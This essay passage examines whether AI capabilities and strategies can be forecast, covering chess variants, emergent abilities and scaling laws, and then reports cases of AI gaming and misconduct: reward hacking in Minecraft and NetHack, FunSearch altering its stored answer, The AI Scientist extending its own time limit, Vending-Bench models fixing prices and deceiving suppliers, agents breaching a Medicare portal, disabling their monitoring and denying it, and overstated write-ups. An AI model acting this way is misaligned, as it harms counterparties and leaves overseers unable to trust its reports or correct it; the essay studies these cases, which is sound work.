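To estimate the piece values, Tomašev and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the result of a game from the difference in the number of each piece. For ordinary chess, the formula gives values close to the traditional ones, which is a reason to trust its values for the variants. A player who still valued a knight at three pawns would make bad exchanges in the variant where pawns can move sideways. Pawns made sideways moves in 99.6 per cent of AlphaZero's games of that variant.

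In the first human tournament without castling, held in Chennai in January 2020, 89 per cent of games had a winner. This fits the forecast, but Tomašev and colleagues give no figure for the same players under ordinary rules. They hypothesise that the differences between variants in AlphaZero's games will carry over to human play. AlphaZero drew more games in every variant when its thinking time was raised to a minute a move. The stalemate rule produced more wins in its games, but Kramnik thought the effect on top-level chess would be minor.

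Self-play can therefore show people a game's strategies before they adopt it. But the researchers had to train AlphaZero to find those strategies, so self-play doesn't show what a program will do before anyone trains it. Wiener's designers could still train their machine in a harmless copy of the world first, but they would find only the loopholes that the copy contained.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

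Language models have produced a similar dispute about forecasting. Researchers can use smaller models to predict quite accurately a large model's average error at guessing the next word. But in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) listed dozens of abilities that large models had and small ones lacked, and that nobody could have predicted by extending a trend. They called these abilities emergent, using the word in a different sense from Bedau.

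Addition is the standard example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites a model with 6 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, that got 1 per cent of three-digit sums right. A model with 13 billion parameters got 8 per cent right, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

Experts have misjudged such abilities. The largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, did no better than chance on a test of word meanings after seeing one example. Its developers suspected that its basic design was the cause and suggested trying another. Google's PaLM later passed the test with a similar design and about three times as many parameters.

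Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness comes from how researchers measure success. For example, if a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently, the chance that the whole answer is correct is $p^5$.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Fully correct answers | Average number of wrong digits |
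|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

As language models grow, the number of wrong digits in their arithmetic answers falls at a steady rate, while the share of fully correct answers rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that GPT-3's arithmetic scores improved much more smoothly when they gave partial credit. According to Stanford HAI, they also made vision models appear to gain abilities suddenly by using a stricter scoring method.

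The Hex programs show the same effect. Their ratings rise by 510 points at every step, but their score against a perfect player stays close to zero and then jumps to 35 per cent. So the smooth progress Jones found depends partly on measuring it by rating.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, because abilities also appeared suddenly in multiple-choice tests, where no answer can be partly correct. Berti and colleagues object that partial credit can be misleading. If the right answer is 9724, an answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. For someone who needs the correct sum, a smooth curve for digits is useful only if it predicts when models will start getting the whole sum right.

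Later evidence on sharp jumps is mixed. Berti and colleagues describe a comparison of thousands of models on 12 tests that found no sharp jumps, and experiments on learning facts that found jumps even with a smooth measure. They also describe a study by Zhao and colleagues (2026) that may explain some of the disagreement. Zhao's team trained 200 to 250 small networks of each size on the same tasks, changing only the random seed. Near the critical size, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between, and the share that succeeded rose smoothly with size. A company that trains one very expensive model could therefore know the odds of success without knowing whether its own run will succeed.

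The best recent forecasts come from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. When small models all score zero on a hard test, there is no trend to extrapolate, so the researchers gave them hints, such as part of a worked solution. Accuracy then rose smoothly with both hint size and model size. The researchers fitted one curve to both and used it to forecast the accuracy of a large model with no hint.

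A forecast based on models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations came within three percentage points of the score that a model trained with a thousand times as many achieved on a test of school mathematics. The true score was 25.9 per cent, and the standard method's forecast was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three tests, hints cut the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

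This is strong evidence that people can forecast some abilities that look sudden. But the method needs an existing test, usually with worked solutions, and a series of models trained in the same way. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a finding that only a minority of task-specific scaling laws extrapolate reliably. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, note that performance on some tasks gets worse as models grow, as it did in Oware.

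### A forecast that would settle the matter

These methods forecast a score that researchers have already chosen to measure. Even with a perfect forecast of the seekers' score in hide-and-seek, nobody could have learned from it that the seekers would ride on boxes. To find out whether people can foresee strategies too, researchers would have to write their predictions down before training and compare them with the results.

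Researchers could take a new game and train small networks on small boards. From the results, they would predict a large program's rating and whether still larger networks would play worse, and list the strategies they expected with a probability for each. Expert players who had seen only the rules would make their own lists. Judges would then count the important strategies that nobody had listed. They would also count the listed strategies that never appeared, because a long enough list will include almost anything.

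If the predicted ratings were accurate but the lists kept missing the strategies that decided games, Yudkowsky's point would apply to training as well as to play. People would know how well a program would do but not which strategies it would use. If the small networks revealed most of the important strategies, designers would have the early warning that Wiener thought they might lack. Some of the games should contain a loophole that the forecasters don't know about, because predicting good play doesn't help a designer find an exploit.

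## Whether the lesson carries over to language models and agents

The program that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners had no background information about boats or races, so it couldn't have inferred that its designers wanted it to finish the course. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about racing and cheating. If exploits come from a lack of such information, language models should produce fewer of them. If games are a special case, agents that write software or run companies should rarely surprise anyone.

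### An imaginary crafting table

In the video game Minecraft, players dig up materials and turn them into tools, which they need to reach better materials. Researchers at OpenAI wanted a program to learn the long series of steps needed to make a diamond pickaxe. A program pressing keys at random would almost never make one, so the researchers first trained a network to imitate people playing the game in online videos.

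The videos don't show which keys the players pressed. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), researchers recorded about 2,000 hours of paid players' keystrokes. They trained a network to infer the keys from the picture, then used its predictions to label the videos.

The imitating network then trained by playing for reward, in experiments of about 1.4 million ten-minute games, or 27 years of play. A crafting table or a wooden pickaxe earned 1 point, an iron pickaxe 4 and a diamond pickaxe 8. A player who obtained every item on the reward list, including three diamonds and one diamond pickaxe, would earn 40 points.

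The network learned to earn points by exploiting a glitch. Dharna and colleagues explain that if a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory, although the player hasn't made it and can't use it. The reward counted these items, so a fake crafting table earned the same point as a real one. But a player needs a real table to make a pickaxe, and 36 of the 40 points depend on having one. The researchers think this is the main reason the network never learned to make even the simplest pickaxe.

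A second version of the network, with extra training on the opening minutes of human games, did not fall into the trap. The researchers say this is because it already made real tables often enough to reach the larger rewards beyond them. It still needed a penalty for drifting too far from human play, and without one it never got past the first four items. The human examples helped a great deal, but only with the extra training on the opening minutes.

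### The Oracle on the first level

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987. In one test, a program earns a reward only when it stands next to the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Earlier methods had made no meaningful progress on this test without human demonstrations.

*Motif* (2023) describes an attempt to help with a language model's general knowledge. The model read pairs of the short messages that NetHack displays, such as "You find a hidden door", and chose the more promising one. A second network learned from these choices to score any message. The program that played the game then trained on a mixture of that score and the task's own reward:

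$$r_{\text{effective}} = \alpha_1 r_{\text{int}} + \alpha_2 r$$

Here $r_{\text{int}}$ is the message score, *r* is the reward for reaching the Oracle, and the two α's set how much each counts. The researchers also divided the message score by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in that game, so a second appearance earned an eighth as much as the first, and a third earned a twenty-seventh. This would have defeated the boat's strategy of hitting the same targets over and over.

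The program succeeded in about 30 per cent of games according to the original account, or 40 per cent according to Dharna and colleagues' later one. But it almost never left the first level. It survived there for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which makes a player hallucinate and see monsters as other characters. The program then stayed near a monster without attacking it. If the program lived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle, and the software that checked for success counted this as a success.

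A program trained on the task's reward alone never found this exploit. The researchers suspect that the language model's preferences led the other program to explore more widely and so reach rarer parts of the game.

The same guidance also made play more human in some ways. Programs trained on NetHack's own score killed their pet in 99.4 per cent of games, because this earns points. Programs trained on the language model's preferences did so in 33.4 per cent, although this figure varied a lot between runs. They still scored higher than the programs trained on the score itself.

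When the researchers reworded the question to the language model without really changing its meaning, the program learned to go down the dungeon and look for the Oracle. When they stopped counting successes during hallucinations, the original version could still find the real Oracle, though less often, so it had been capable of the intended solution and the exploit was just easier.

Broad knowledge also hasn't made unfamiliar games easy for language models. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, agents play new games and have to work out the rules as efficiently as they can. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in mid-2026. The next-best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent.

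### Code that reaches the scorer

Programming tasks are like games in that a computer can run the code and score it. But a chess program can only choose legal moves, while code can sometimes access the software that scores it. Reasoning models told to beat a strong chess engine have sometimes tampered with the game instead of outplaying the engine.

FunSearch, a DeepMind system from 2023, uses a language model to write short programs, runs them, and has the model improve the best ones. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that some programs altered their own inputs or returned a type of number that the scorer was not designed to handle. FunSearch also found where the computer stored the correct answer and changed it to something easier to match.

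The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them, had two hours for each experiment. When one ran out of time, the system edited its code to allow four hours instead of making the experiment faster. Its developers say that, for now, such attempts are easy to spot and block. They could read what the system had changed, as with Samuel's printouts.

A language model's output can also mislead another model that assesses it. In a project called ACES, one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required, with the aim of collecting puzzles for every combination of skills. In one experiment, the first model began adding false comments to simple scripts, for example that a script needed tree traversal, and the second model based its labels on these comments without checking the code. This made the collection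 look more sophisticated than it was. The researchers fixed the problem by hiding the comments from the labelling model.

A score can also bring out ordinary strategies. In *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave models from 2025 12 programming problems and a budget that shrank with everything they wrote or tested. The instructions explained the rules but recommended no strategy. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted many problems and came first in all four contests, while GPT-5-Codex attempted only those it was likely to solve and came second. GPT-5-Codex's best run scored higher than Gemini's, with 29 of 54 points, while the leading models averaged about 15. Copies of the same model also approached the same problem in quite different ways.

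Sometimes it is unclear whether a model has found a loophole or just done half the job. Willison (2026) relays the story of a developer who asked GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review. Nothing worked afterwards, because the model had disabled every feature and marked each one for reactivation once the fixes were complete. A product with every feature disabled has few security holes, so it would pass a narrow test. A careful engineer might also disable features during repairs, but would probably ask first.

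### Businesses with a bank balance for a score

Vending-Bench is a simulated business in which a language model runs a vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. In the first version, the main surprise was the models' incompetence. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that every model had runs that failed because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in what the paper calls a "meltdown" loop.

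The models have since become much better at it. Andon Labs tests AI agents on running businesses, and its *Vending-Bench 2* scores a model on the money it has after a simulated year. In another version, called the Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location, which gives them a reason to fix prices.

Suppose two models each run a vending machine selling a snack that costs $1 wholesale. If competition pushes the price down to $1.20 and they split 100 customers a day, each makes $10. If they agree to charge $2 and 80 people still buy, each makes $40. A model that breaks the agreement and charges $1.90 might win all 80 customers and make $72, until the other responds. If the models are scored on their bank balances, both making the agreement and breaking it can raise a model's score, and there is no penalty for violating competition law.

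Some models do collude, but the record differs from one model to the next.

| Model | Date (2026) | Price-fixing | Treatment of suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | some, but less than earlier models | no deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | the only model in its Arena test to start it | invented a rival's lower quote |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | none | invented price histories and misstated agreed terms |
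| GPT-6 Sol | September | none | kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | September | none | hid duplicate shipments |

The May results in Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) suggested that honesty might be a disadvantage, since Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models but performed worse. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Fable 5 had formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. It had also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Then Claude Opus 5 set a record average of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

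Later results show that dishonesty doesn't guarantee higher earnings on Vending-Bench. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 without colluding. Opus 5.5 deceived its suppliers and averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5. Each average comes from only six runs.

None of this is as inventive as riding on a box by pushing yourself. Price fixing is unwanted, but businesses have done it for centuries, and anyone listing the likely strategies beforehand would have included it. A model may also treat a simulated business as a game in which bluffing is fair, as it is in poker, and act differently with real suppliers.

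Financial trouble may matter too. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) simulated small businesses run by agents, and many of the businesses went bankrupt. The researchers found that pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents used, and that some of the available tools were harmful. Because they supplied the tools themselves, the results are evidence of what agents will choose, but little evidence of what agents would invent.

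### What happened outside the simulations

OpenAI had published 19 cases from its own agents by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one from June, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

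On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) quotes the company's suggestion that the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, though OpenAI also said it had no satisfying explanation.

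These counts can't show how common such behaviour is, because the rate depends on how many tasks the nineteen cases came from, and a company can only publish what it has noticed. They do show that unwelcome surprises also happen outside games. They also make Wiener's worry about monitoring concrete, because an operator who relies on a monitor to know when to step in loses that signal if the agent weakens the monitor.

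### From cap sets to the Unique Games Conjecture

FunSearch, the system that altered its own answer key, also made a real discovery on the cap set problem. The goal is to choose as many points as possible from a grid without any three lying on a line. Each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, and three points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. In two dimensions the answer is four of the nine points, for example the four whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. Higher dimensions have far too many combinations to check.

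FunSearch looked for a short program that ranks the points, so that adding them in that order produces a large set. One high-scoring program, written for a variant of the problem, treated coordinates alike if their positions had the same remainder when divided by four. From this the researchers realised that the set must have a hidden symmetry, and they restricted the search to symmetric sets. That led to the largest improvement in 20 years in the known lower bound on the size of cap sets.

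Novikov had not expected it to work so well, because the language models of the time were simple and had no advanced knowledge of the problem. The result was readable code, so the people involved could learn from it. Grandmasters had a much harder time learning from AlphaZero's concepts, which had no names.

The Unique Games Conjecture is a far bigger result. Its "games" are puzzles, each with many unknowns and a fixed list of values they can take. Every rule links two unknowns so that the value of one determines the other. If some answer obeys all the rules, you can find it quickly by guessing one value, using the rules to work out the rest, and trying another value if they clash.

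The conjecture says that once the best answer breaks even a tiny share of the rules, it becomes NP-hard to tell such puzzles apart from ones where every answer breaks nearly all the rules. A fast method for telling them apart would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

The conjecture matters because it implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard. One example is splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The standard method guarantees about 87.8 per cent of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing more is NP-hard.

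OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, with a version for the proof checker Lean. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). The proof is a better example of what Holland had in mind than anything from chess or Go, because the construction was new to someone who had spent years on the problem.

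Defenders of the special-case view can still say that theorem proving is close to a game, but their special case would then include most of mathematics.

### A training method that the models did not find

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published a less flattering test a day later. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), it asked whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. If *b* is the result without a new method, *h* the result with the human method and *m* the result with the model's, the share of the gain that a model recovers is

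$$\frac{m-b}{h-b}$$

GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 recovered 2 per cent, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Their write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method.

### Whether exact checking explains the difference

The models in Epoch AI's test could try their methods and measure the results, although the scores were expensive to get and noisy. It is therefore not quite right to explain the difference by saying that a computer can check a proof but not a research idea.

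Suppose a new method improves a model by 1 per cent, and that identical training runs typically differ from their average by 1 per cent through chance. A researcher then needs about eight runs with the method and eight without it to be reasonably confident that the improvement isn't luck. At $100 a run, testing each idea costs $1,600, so a few thousand dollars pays for two or three tests. A proof checker can reject thousands of bad proofs for less money, and it never accepts a bad proof by chance.

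Noise also makes false successes likely. If a test passes a useless idea 5 per cent of the time, a researcher who tries 20 useless ideas has a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one pass. This may partly explain why the write-ups were too optimistic, though a model can also overstate a result it has measured correctly.

A checker has to be exact, and the system it checks must not be able to alter it. FunSearch's scorer compared each answer exactly with the stored one, which didn't help once the stored answer had changed. Lean can establish that a proof is correct, but Moshkovitz had to recognise that the construction was new.

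The two results differ in too many other ways to credit the checker alone. The tasks differed, and perhaps so did the models and the amount of computation. Epoch AI chose its task before it knew how the models would do, while the Unique Games proof became famous because it succeeded. A fair comparison would include the famous conjectures that the same system tried and failed to prove.

So exact checking probably explains part of the gap, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. I doubt that it explains most of it.

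### Where the comparison with games breaks down

AlphaGo Zero trained without any human games, so any opening it played was its own. But language models train on so much text that it is hard to tell whether they discovered something or remembered it, as Epoch AI's newer models showed.

A program that rediscovers an idea hasn't necessarily copied it, though. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design experiments with entangled light. He thought the equipment he allowed could produce entanglement in nine dimensions at most. The program reached ten by using a trick from a famous experiment of the early 1990s. Krenn didn't know about that experiment, and the program had only a list of optical parts. If a language model had done the same, many people would have assumed the old paper was in its training data.

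After language models learn to imitate human text, developers usually train them further on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. The models' successes are therefore partly evidence for Silver and Sutton's emphasis on learning from experience.

A bigger difference is that a language model, unlike the CoastRunners program, can take instructions in plain English and can often describe what its user meant. When it exploits a loophole anyway, either it misinterpreted what the user wanted or its training gave more weight to the score.

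Open-ended goals come with constraints that nobody thinks to write down. When researchers trained a network to control the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor, it kept the plasma stable for two seconds using magnetic coils meant for another purpose. The physicists were amazed that this worked, but they asked the team never to do it again because it put so much mechanical strain on the machine. The researchers then retrained the network without access to those coils.

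That network had no information about the strain. A language model trained on enough engineering text might have had it, which is the best reason to hope that broad knowledge will prevent some exploits. The Vending-Bench results are a reason not to count on it, because a language model's training text on business certainly includes the point that cheating suppliers is wrong.

### Evidence that would decide

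To test whether exact checking is what makes mathematics easier for a model, researchers could give it a set of new problems, with a proof checker available for a random half of them, and have experts grade all the answers. If the model did nearly as well without the checker, exact checking would not be the reason.

They could also reverse Epoch AI's test by making research more like a game. They would run many training experiments in advance, average out the noise, and let the agents look up any result for free. If the agents then recovered most of the human gain, cost and noise had been holding them back. If they still recovered only about 15 per cent, the problem would be thinking of the method, which better scores would not fix.

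For exploits, the most useful missing number is how many tasks the agents carried out without incident. Simulations also need more runs, since 9 cartels in 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 43 to 95 per cent. Andon Labs or someone else could run the same model a hundred times with an instruction to obey competition law and a hundred times without it. If the instruction ended the price-fixing but models kept deceiving suppliers in ways it didn't mention, telling a model what you want would prevent only the exploits you had already thought of.

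The special-case view should be tested without a simulator. An agent could run a real shop for a year under human supervision, after experienced shopkeepers had written down every strategy they expected it to use. Customers, suppliers and an accountant would judge the results. It would be strong evidence against the view if the shop did well because of a strategy that wasn't on the list and other shopkeepers then began to copy it.
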